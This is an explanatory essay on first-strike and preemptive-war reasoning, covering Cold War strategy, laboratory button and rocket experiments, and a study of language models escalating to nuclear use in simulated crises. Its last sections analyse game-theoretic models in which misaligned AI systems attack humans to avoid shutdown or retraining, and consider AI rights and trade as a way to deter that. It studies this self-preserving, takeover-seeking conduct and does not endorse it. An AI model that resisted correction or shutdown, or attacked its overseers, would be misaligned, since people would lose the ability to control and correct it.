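The superpowers' 1972 agreements applied some of this reasoning. One limited missile defences so that each side's retaliation would still get through. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the agreements were arguably based on the idea that mutual vulnerability creates stability.

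### Where the idea of a stable balance came from

Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this kind of stability to the model of false alarms in Schelling's 1958 paper, which drew on his training as a macroeconomist. Strategists often present the stability as a result of game theory.

Wilson shows that this model has the same mathematics as the models of national income that Schelling built in the 1940s. An equilibrium is stable if a small disturbance dies away. To test this, Schelling multiplied the two sides' responses to a small change in each other's behaviour and checked whether the product was below 1. In the earlier illustration, each side changed by half as much as the other had, so the product was 0.25 and the equilibrium was stable. This test does not measure how safe the equilibrium is, because after a disturbance the chance of a mistaken attack may return to a level that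 was already high.

By 1956, two years before Schelling's paper, Wohlstetter's group had recommended protecting American bombers. Wilson argues that Wohlstetter and others adopted the idea of stability to justify policies they already preferred. He broadens this criticism in his book *Strange Stability*. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says the scientists who promoted arms control seemed progressive but ended up protecting existing institutions and ruling out more radical change.

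The word "stabilising" has been easy to misuse. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, complained that people called weapons they liked stabilising and weapons they disliked destabilising. But the case for protecting weapons requires only that protection lower F and raise S. It doesn't depend on Schelling's model or on anyone's motives for adopting that model.

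### Inspection and communication

Inspection mainly changes q, the probability that the rival is about to strike. Suppose a side with the original threshold of 40 per cent puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent. If inspectors find that the rival's bombers are unarmed and the side lowers its estimate to 30 per cent, it can hold back. This works even if the two sides don't trust each other. Schelling pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

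Inspection can also slow an arms race. Suppose each side feels safe as long as its rival has less than twice as many missiles. If each can count the other's missiles, they can stop at a modest number, but if they have to guess, they may keep building. When Schelling wrote, Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. He thought that Soviet leaders might want the Americans to learn the truth, because an exaggerated estimate could set off an American build-up that the Soviets would have to match.

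The main danger is that the same information helps an attacker aim. Suppose inspectors learn where the missiles are, and this raises F from 8 to 9.5. The belief threshold falls to about 14 per cent, so the side that had lowered its estimate to 30 per cent should now strike. The satellite photographs of the early 1960s eased American fears of a missile gap but also made some strategists worry about a Soviet first strike.

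Methods of hiding weapons can also improve faster than methods of finding them. Between two conferences on a nuclear test ban, someone discovered a way to disguise tests, which made the ban look harder to police.

Communication is most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. Schelling wanted the superpowers to settle in advance who would contact whom, and to station observers in each other's countries who could check a suspicious event within hours. He noticed that the two sides already communicated through their actions. Patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines, and by 1960 both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons, though they had signed no agreement to do so. Each probably expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

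Unwritten rules like these have to be simple. Each side can recognise a complete halt to testing, but might not notice if its rival avoided only certain sizes of bomb. The rules are also fragile because nobody has formally promised to keep them.

### More time to decide

A government whose weapons can survive an attack can take longer to decide whether one is happening. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling describes two ways to keep a retaliatory force. A country can detect an attack with radar and satellites and launch its weapons before the enemy's arrive, or it can protect them well enough to survive a surprise attack. Relying on warning leaves only minutes for a decision. If both sides could attack instantly, he wrote, a crisis would depend on "who first finds the suspense unbearable".

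The US Air Force relied on warning. Wilson reports that by October 1957 General Thomas Power was putting up to a third of his bombers on fifteen-minute alert. This made them harder to catch on the ground but more likely to take off because of a false alarm. The Air Force therefore adopted a procedure called "fail-safe", which Wohlstetter had recommended. Bombers would fly to a fixed point and continue to their targets only if they received a special order. This gave commanders more time and lowered the chance of a mistaken attack.

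It also created a new risk, because the other side could mistake one of these flights for a real attack. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviet Union could tell the difference. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that if both countries sent up their bombers at the same time, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that the other had attacked.

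Military plans can also take away the time that well-protected weapons provide. Davis warned against plans that rely on hitting enemy missiles and leaders promptly, because a first strike is more likely to reach them. Plans to launch while under attack create a similar pressure, because commanders who doubt they could launch in time may decide they must launch earlier.

Davis wanted officials to keep reminding leaders that even a first strike could not save their country. If leaders accept this, W and S are both terrible and the difference between them matters much less. He also recommended war games and better briefings, because people in a crisis tend to focus on the best or worst case. He could not test his models of these decisions against real nuclear crises, but he based them partly on psychological experiments and historical cases.

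A slow procedure is dangerous if the people who have to give the order could be killed or lose their communications in an attack. In that case, waiting lowers S. Leaders may respond by giving military commanders more authority in advance, but those commanders may have worse information.

### Attack and defence

States that want only to protect themselves can still frighten each other, because a weapon bought for defence may also be useful for attack. This problem is called the security dilemma. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on two conditions, which combine to give four cases: whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

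| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell the two apart | Even peaceful states must behave like aggressors, as many thought in Europe before 1914 | States still alarm each other, but can be fairly safe, as in most of history |
| States can tell the two apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may succeed, as it might if submarines were easy to find | Peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone, as they can if submarines are hard to find |

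A stronger defence lowers F and raises S. In 1914 the armies hurried to move first, but the navies expected submarines, mines and coastal defences to make an attack on a harbour hopeless, so each prepared to defend itself.

States can sometimes agree to give the defender this advantage. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan would be too weak to defeat the American navy far from Japanese waters, and the Americans would find it hard to attack Japan. The arrangement suited two countries that wanted to keep what they had, but it could not satisfy a Japanese government that wanted to conquer Southeast Asia.

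Attack and defence are also often hard to tell apart. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they can't be used until enemy aircraft arrive, but Egypt used them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Defence keeps the peace only if leaders know how strong it is. Trenches and machine guns favoured defenders in 1914, but the generals learned this only after the war had begun.

### Can a stronger attack leave states better off?

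Jervis's table suggests that states suffer whenever attack becomes easier. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states' welfare falls at first as attack becomes easier, but later rises again. In their model, two equal states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. A state that wins a war takes over the other and no longer needs an army.

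A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose each state has an income of 1 a year.

| Balance | What happens | Average income left to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Defence much stronger | Each spends 0.05 on arms and keeps the peace | 0.95 |
| Attack and defence about equal | Each spends 0.4 on arms and keeps the peace | 0.6 |
| Attack and defence about equal | A long war costs the winner 1 a year | 0.5 |
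| Attack much stronger | A short war costs the winner 0.2 a year | 0.9 |

In the last row, the winner gets the combined income of 2 minus its war costs of 0.2, and the loser gets nothing. The average is 0.9, much better than under an armed peace that uses up 40 per cent of everyone's income.

Bressler and colleagues give two reasons for the recovery. When attack is much stronger, moving first improves a state's chance of winning far more than an extra army does, so states spend less on arms. Wars are also more likely to end in a quick victory than in stalemate. One of their examples is China's Warring States period (475 to 221 BC). By its end, better siege weapons had made conquest easier, and the state of Qin took the whole country in nine years. Japan likewise had more than a century of civil war before its unification brought a long peace.

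An average of 0.9 looks less attractive to the state that ends up with nothing. The argument also supports conquest only if the war is short and ends the rivalry. Bressler and colleagues themselves say that states do best when defence is very strong, and that uniting by agreement is better than conquest. They list six invasions, from Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 to Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, that the attackers expected to be quick but that turned into long wars. A government that counts on a short war may therefore end up with the outcome in the third row, a long war.

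The model also covers wars so destructive, as nuclear war could be, that even certain victory would be worse than peace. Bressler and colleagues conclude that neither side would then attack, whatever the balance between attack and defence. But such destruction guarantees only that P is above F. If W is still above S, the two sides are in a stag hunt, and fear can lead them to attack.

### Parties nobody has observed

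A government may also be wrong about who is involved, as the Americans were when Chinese troops surprised them in Korea in 1950. An unseen party can lower F by punishing an attacker, but it can also attack a side that has done nothing.

This problem is central to the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin. According to the argument, a civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks how far such advice holds when nobody knows who else is out there. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam examined assume a fixed set of players.

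Suppose a civilisation wants only to survive for as long as possible and knows its neighbour will attack in every period after the first. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any period in which nobody attacks it. Each attack by the neighbour has a 99 per cent chance of destroying it, while each of its own strikes has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the neighbour. The table shows its chance of surviving to the start of each period if no one else acts.

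| | First period | Second period | Third period | Expected periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the neighbour | 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
| Leave it alone | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.91 |

Striking is better by about 0.72 periods. Now suppose there are parties the civilisation has not seen. In the worst case for a strike, these parties destroy the neighbour themselves, protect the civilisation if it showed restraint, and attack it if it struck. Restraint is then better by about 0.9 periods, giving almost 2.8 expected periods compared with about 1.9 for striking.

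Let w be the probability that any unseen party acts. Striking is certain to be better on average only if

(1 − w) × 0.722 ≥ w × 0.9,

which means that w can be at most 0.445. Below that figure, striking is better whatever else the civilisation believes about the unseen parties. Above it, some beliefs favour restraint, but others still favour striking. A civilisation that thought unseen parties would probably act, but would treat it the same whatever it did, might still have good reason to strike.

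The threshold falls over longer periods mainly because unseen parties might help. Without help, the civilisation faces a 10 per cent risk in every period even after destroying its neighbour, so striking can add only about 7 expected periods, however far ahead it looks. A helper that made survival almost certain could add nearly 180 expected periods over two hundred later periods. The table compares the thresholds with and without the possibility of help.

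| Periods after the first | Help is possible | No one helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The figure of 0.039 therefore depends on a very powerful helper. All the figures in the table also depend on the assumption that an unseen party could be close enough to respond by the next period. If no unseen party could respond before the fifth later period, the threshold over six later periods would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. In the model, the civilisation also sticks to one course, and an attack either destroys its target or does no damage.

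Dam does not recommend restraint. Advice to cooperate or do nothing is similarly limited if it considers only the neighbour, and unseen parties can make a strike safer. In one example, the neighbour is harmless but a strong hidden enemy is about to attack. Striking the neighbour reveals the civilisation to a second, weaker enemy, which attacks first and probably fails. The strong enemy now thinks its target may already be gone and attacks someone else. By striking, the civilisation can expect to survive for 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

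## What do people and language models do in first-strike experiments?

Few wars have begun with a preemptive strike, and nobody can rerun them with different payoffs. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs so that attacking brings no gain, then see whether people attack anyway.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used what they call the first-strike game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike. The attacker gets none of the victim's money. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, explains that this removes economic gain as a motive and lets researchers isolate the effect of fear.

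A selfish player who trusted the other would have no reason to strike. But some players might enjoy ruining the other player, and others might strike because they fear meeting such a person. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear could lead up to 80 per cent of subjects to strike. Mutual trust made players much less hostile.

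A spiteful player will strike even an opponent who cannot strike back, but a frightened player has no reason to.

### Pressing the button first

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested this difference with a simpler game, which two strangers play once. Each starts with 1,500 yen and has 60 seconds in which they can press a button on a screen. If neither presses, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and cannot retaliate.

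Almost half of the players pressed the button when both players had one, but only one person in 26 did when the other player had no button. Most of the attackers in the first group were therefore probably afraid rather than spiteful.

The game is a stag hunt. P is 1,500 yen, F is 1,400 and S is 500. If both players press and each is equally likely to be faster, W averages 950. The belief threshold is then 100 / (100 + 450), or about 18 per cent. Since almost half the players attacked, a player could expect to earn about 1,000 yen by holding back and about 1,175 by attacking. The attackers' fear was justified, although everyone would have earned more if nobody had attacked.

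Two later experiments changed the amounts. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) tested 176 students in Japan with a smaller loss for the victim. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) had 399 students play alone or in groups of three. The table includes only the games from the second experiment that were between two individuals.

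| Experiment | Starting money (yen) | Cost of striking | Loss when struck | Belief threshold | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | 1,500 | 100 | 1,000 | 18% | Almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2016 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 40% | About 40% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

The threshold helps explain why fewer people attacked in 2017 than in 2013, but not why about 40 per cent attacked in 2016, when the threshold was highest. Players may have worried more about how much they could lose, since a victim lost four fifths of the starting money in 2016 but only half in 2017. The experiments differed in other ways. In 2016, for example, players had five minutes to decide before the game began.

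Groups of three attacked a lone opponent about twice as often as individuals attacked each other. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups may have expected a lone player to be frightened and therefore dangerous. This would be the fear of another's fear that Schelling described. If the groups did expect this, they were wrong, because individuals attacked groups about as often as they attacked each other.

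Belonging to different groups did not by itself make people more aggressive. In the 2017 experiment, the researchers divided students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students attacked members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate. Men attacked more often than women, 30 per cent against 5 per cent.

### Was it only fear?

A repeat of the experiment in China casts some doubt on the finding that people attack only from fear. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, Liu, Song and Li (2022) analysed the choices of 140 students. When both players had a button, 57 per cent pressed it. When only one player had a button, 32 per cent of those who had it pressed it, far more than the one in 26 in Japan.

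These attackers may have been spiteful, but some may have misunderstood the game. The instructions asked players to protect their money and described pressing the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss. Pressing may therefore have seemed like a sensible precaution, even against an opponent who could do nothing.

A second game added a blue button that took 10 coins from each player and prevented any further attack. The original red button took 10 coins from the attacker and 100 from the victim. When both players could act, 46 per cent chose blue and only 13 per cent chose red, so most people who wanted to disarm their opponent did not want to cause more harm than necessary. When the opponent was harmless, 17 per cent still chose red, and 11 per cent paid for blue even though there was nothing to protect themselves from. This suggests that at least some players were confused.

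*War or Peace?* used the same two buttons with American, Chinese and Japanese participants. In each country, most of those who had pressed red switched to blue when they could. However, real rivalries had more effect than a preference for Klee or Kandinsky. Chinese and Japanese participants were more likely to stay with red when facing each other than when facing Americans, though only 15 per cent of the Chinese and 24 per cent of the Japanese did so.

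Liu and colleagues also asked players how much they feared being attacked and how much they hoped not to be. Players facing an armed opponent reported more of both. Those who reported more fear were more likely to attack, and the researchers concluded that hope had the opposite effect. But players answered after deciding, so someone who had attacked might have exaggerated their fear to justify the attack.

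### Rockets

In the button game, players can attack from the start. Abbink and colleagues studied what happens when players first have to build the means to attack. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player chose between two lotteries that paid between A$1.70 and A$3.40, and could also buy one "rocket" (described in the instructions as a token) for A$1.

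In any round, a player could pay A$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings, received only a tenth of later ones and could no longer strike. If both had the same number, both suffered these losses. If the striker had fewer, only the striker did.

Selfish players who reason backwards from the end should never strike or buy a rocket, because a strike in the last round costs money and brings nothing. But a player who is ahead and expects the other player to keep buying rockets may save money by striking, because a strike costs less than two more rockets. Some strikes may therefore have been attempts to end an expensive arms race.

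The researchers ran four treatments. In the open treatment, both players started with no rockets and could see each other's total. In the hidden treatment, they could not see each other's total. In the unequal treatment, one player started with half a rocket. The trading treatment kept this unequal start and added a way for the players to earn more together.

| Treatment | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets per player |
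|---|---|---|
| Open | 13 of 29 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| Unequal | 21 of 30 (70%) | A$2.43 |
| Unequal, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | A$3.27 |

In 12 pairs in the open treatment, both players bought a rocket every round, spending A$12 each, and neither struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of these ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared.

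In the hidden treatment, one player was ahead without knowing it in 16 pairs, and none of those players struck. All three strikes were between players with equal numbers, so both lost, and one of the strikers said afterwards that striking had been a mistake. A player who is unsure of a rival's intentions has a reason to attack, but not knowing the rival's strength makes an attack riskier. This deterrent effect was probably strong because a player who misjudged the other's strength was certain to be ruined. Secrecy left spending on rockets about the same as in the open treatment.

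A lead of half a rocket was especially dangerous, and 15 of the 21 strikes in the unequal treatment happened at that lead. If the weaker player then bought a rocket and the stronger did not, the weaker would be ahead by the next round. With a lead of one and a half rockets, the stronger player could wait to see the purchase and still be ahead, much as a government with well-protected missiles has time to check an alarm. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a lead at least this large.

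In the trading treatment, the two players could divide A$7 each round instead of taking their lottery winnings. Those who stayed at peace almost always agreed on A$3.50 each, which was more than any lottery paid. A strike ended this trade for good. Trade raised P, but it also showed players every round that the other was willing to be fair, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. European countries traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war, so these effects are not always enough to keep the peace.

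When the researchers asked people in the open and hidden treatments why they had bought rockets, 82 per cent of the buyers gave insurance or security as the reason, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike. But three players in the open treatment struck in the last round, when they were ahead and no longer in danger. They paid A$1.50 to ruin the other player, apparently out of spite, though such spite may be rare.

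### Preventive war and promises

In all these games, a player may fear an attack. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) removed that fear in *Preventive Wars* to study the preventive motive alone. A rising player and a declining player divide a prize worth 1 in each of two stages. The rising player makes an offer, and only the declining player can choose to fight. The winner of a fight gets the whole prize of 2, any earlier division is cancelled, and each side loses C. The declining player is likely to win a fight in the first stage and likely to lose one in the second.

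Suppose the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning now and C is 0.4. Fighting at once is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2 to the declining player on average, but the rising player can offer at most 1 in the first stage. After accepting, the declining player would be too weak to gain by fighting in the second stage, so a selfish rising player would then offer nothing. War is therefore certain if both players are selfish and reason correctly. If C rises to 0.8, fighting is worth only 0.8, and the rising player can prevent war with a first offer of at least that much. If the rising player could make a binding promise of 0.7 in each stage, both would prefer peace even when C is 0.4. The declining player would get 1.4 instead of 1.2, and the rising player would keep 0.6 instead of the 0 it could expect from fighting.

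Abbink and colleagues found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit to its second offer, as the theory predicts, but the differences were much smaller than predicted. People sometimes kept the peace when selfish players would have fought, and sometimes fought when selfish players would not have. Letting players send each other messages or play repeatedly with the same partner also reduced wars. Very high fighting costs almost eliminated war if the first offer was large enough, while low costs made war more likely.

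*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) also reports that conflict in the laboratory increased sharply when players could not make binding promises. When power was shifting, hiding information from players made no significant difference.

Khan tested Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, using payoffs for which arming was the only equilibrium if the players could not talk. Even with these payoffs, players armed less often when they could exchange messages first. Khan also tested their later model, in which a third party provokes a conflict. More players chose the aggressive option in some of the treatments where a third party made a recommendation, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Players may have ignored the recommendation, in which case the experiment did not reproduce the fear that leads to conflict in the model.

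### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and reply in text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

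On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action had changed was told it was an accident. Its rival therefore had to judge whether an attack was deliberate, as in Schelling's work on false alarms.

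One scenario was built around fear of a first strike. In it, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war against GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn, the only time in the tournament that any model did so deliberately. Against Gemini, GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", one step below all-out war, but an accident escalated this to all-out war. Claude was more cautious against Gemini. On the fourth turn, it wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and de-escalated.

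These games are too few to establish how often fear of a first strike leads a model to attack. GPT-5.2, for example, played the scenario only twice, winning once. The full tournament shows more broadly how far each model went.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
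| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

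Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. A known last turn removes the threat of later punishment, and a side that is about to lose gets little from continued peace, so P falls and there is less reason to protect it. But Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

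The models also behaved differently in the same scenario. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, they escalated quickly, and the game ended after 16 turns.

Payne sees support for theories of preventive war in the models' written reasoning. In every game about a rising and a declining power, he found the argument that "this opportunity may not come again". But this was in the scenario the models were given, and Claude quoted the instruction when explaining its choice. The models had learned to use the argument, but the games do not show that they would have thought of it unprompted. The written explanations also do not prove what caused a choice, since a model may give a plausible reason that had little effect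 on what it chose.

The games also rewarded winning, and the nuclear deaths in them were imaginary. A player told to win territory may reasonably treat a nuclear weapon as just another move. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but no people played his game. Without human results from the same game, we cannot tell how much of the violence came from the models and how much from the rules.

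### From small stakes to real crises

The sums in the laboratory were small. The 1,000 yen at stake in the 2017 button game was worth about nine dollars, and students in the rocket experiment earned an average of A$31.50. Multiplying every payoff by a million would leave the belief threshold unchanged, so the size of the stakes matters less than the ratios between the payoffs, which are different in real wars.

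In the original button game, striking first cost the attacker 100 of its 1,500 yen. If it had cost 500 yen, F would have fallen to 1,000 and W to 750, and the threshold would have risen from 18 to 67 per cent. A nuclear attacker might lose an even larger share of what it has, so the share of students who pressed the button is a poor guide to how many governments would launch. Small sums may also make people careless or make it easier to be cruel to a stranger.

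The students were anonymous, and most of those who played the button game had a minute or less to act, with no way to talk. Leaders have advisers and allies, can contact their rivals and have to answer for what they do. Some of these differences should make leaders more careful. Others, such as having advisers, may not, since groups of three attacked lone opponents more often than individuals did, even after five minutes of discussion.

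The wording of a game may also matter. Researchers wrote "token" and "deactivate" instead of "rocket" and "attack" so that players would respond to the payoffs, but the neutral words also remove much of the moral resistance to starting a war. Payne's scenarios instead gave the models dramatic roles, such as a declining power whose rivals were watching for weakness.

For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence of what makes attacks more or less common than of how common attacks are. Within one experiment, the players face the same kind of opponent for similar sums, so the fall from 45 to 10 per cent in the rocket game probably came from hiding the other side's strength. But the 45 per cent figure depends on the price of a rocket, the damage from a strike and the people who played.

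## Does the argument apply to conflicts over advanced AI?

Two recent proposals apply first-strike reasoning to artificial intelligence. One is about conflict between people and AI systems, and the other about rival states racing to build them.

### People against AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI systems that are about as capable as people and can carry out long-term plans of their own. Salib and Goldstein expect these systems to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people do not want. Their argument depends on how the systems behave, not on whether they are conscious. The paper leaves out systems so weak that people can always control them and systems so strong that they could defeat humanity without risk.

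Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans ignore the AI | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores humans | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

For both sides P is 3,000, F is 5,000, W is 1,000 and S is 0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The preemptive motive is easy to accept, because an AI that expects people to shut it down has a reason to resist. The predatory motive needs more support. Salib and Goldstein derive it partly from property law. A company owns the AI it makes, and if the AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI would likewise rather use the company's computers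 for its own ends.

They assume that a one-sided attack destroys only a sixth of the total value, reducing it from 6,000 to 5,000, and that the attacker keeps the rest. If the attack destroyed more than half, F would be below 3,000 and the game would be a stag hunt. Also, if 5,000 is the payoff for a clean success and failure leads to the open conflict worth 1,000, attacking a peaceful rival is better than restraint only when the chance of success is above one half. A chance that high is a lot to assume when the two sides have roughly equal power.

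Salib and Goldstein also treat humanity as a single player. But they point out that a company would get the benefit of shutting down its AI, while everyone else would bear most of the risk of retaliation. F could therefore be higher than P for the company but lower for humanity as a whole. They accept that the real game might be a stag hunt or chicken, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

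*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay on an online forum, tries other payoffs for a world where humans and AI systems already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, peace is worth 3,500 to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 3,000 to humans but 4,000 to the AI. Humans would keep the peace if they trusted the AI to do the same, but the AI does better by attacking either way, so both attack. With deep dependence, peace is worth 4,000 to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 2,000 to humans and 3,000 to the AI. This is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to keep the peace if the other does. Since mutual attack is worth 500 and being attacked without attacking is worth 0, humans should hold back unless they put the chance of an AI attack above 80 per cent. The AI should hold back unless it puts the chance of a human attack above 67 per cent.

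### Why a right not to be harmed would fail

Laws that only threaten punishment would not deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down, because it has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would make people treat an obedient AI somewhat better, though people could still exploit it by making it work mostly for them.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans exploit the AI |
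|---|---|---|
| AI obeys | 3,000 each | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

An exploited AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone. Both sides are better off than in open conflict. But people are safe only while they exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could attack and get a payoff of 5,000.

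The arrangement also depends on the size of the payoffs. People must give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and must keep more than 3,000 or they would have no reason to exploit it. They can do this if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999, even though the original game is a prisoner's dilemma in both cases.

The promise is also hard to believe. People lose whatever the AI gains from the right, so they always have a reason to revoke it. An AI that expected them to revoke it would attack before they could, and people who foresaw this would attack first.

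### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. Someone might give an AI computing time in return for a vaccine, and either could sue if the other did not deliver. The AI needs property rights so that nobody can confiscate what it earns.

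In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack would bring, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt.

The problem with this calculation is that Salib and Goldstein set the attacker's total payoff at 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if attacking wiped out everything it had already earned. This assumption determines the result in a smaller example from their appendix. A surprise attack is worth 10 and each of three exchanges is worth 4, so trading to the end brings 12, while a side that attacks in the last round gets only 10. If it could keep the 8 it had already earned, it would get 18 and should attack. Both sides would foresee this, so each would have reason to attack a round earlier, and so on back to the first round.

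If attackers keep their earlier gains, only future trade can restrain them. With a discount factor of δ from one exchange to the next, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but if δ is 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000.

This requirement is less extreme than it looks if exchanges are frequent. With one exchange a day, a δ of 0.9994 means that a payoff a year away counts for about 80 per cent as much as one today. However, the risk that trade will end matters as much as impatience. If the other side had a one in a thousand chance each day of attacking and winning, or about 30 per cent a year, a surprise attack would be worth more than trade even to a side that did not discount the future at all.

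Trade worth only slightly more than 5,000 would not make peace safe either, because trading with a rival who is equally likely to trade or attack is the better choice only if trade is worth more than 6,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be far larger. They would also grant the rights early, while people could still dominate the AI systems, because giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice and therefore a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

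They cite evidence that trade prevents violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, neither side expected to become so capable that it would no longer need the other.

### When one side outgrows the other

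Daniel Filan put this objection to Salib on the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Filan recalled von Neumann's argument for bombing the Soviet Union today instead of tomorrow. He argued that AI systems are easier to improve than people, so both sides may foresee a time when the AI systems could take everything. People would want to strike before then, and the AI systems would want to strike before people did. Salib agreed that if both sides could predict a war in the near future, they would have reason to start it now. He also said that a model with two players and no discount rate was only meant to "pump intuitions".

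Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep trade useful for longer than most people expect. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300 and earning $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. But the argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. Filan added that wages might fall below what people need to survive, or that explaining a job to a person might be more trouble than doing it. Salib accepted that either could happen.

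Comparative advantage shows only that trade is worth something to the stronger side. To prevent an attack, trade has to be worth more than what the stronger side could expect to seize, and that amount grows as attacking becomes safer. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. If the AI's chance later rose to 95 per cent, it could expect 76 per cent from a war, and people could keep at most 24 per cent without provoking one. People who foresee this have a preventive reason to fight now, unless the gains from trade will make up for their smaller share.

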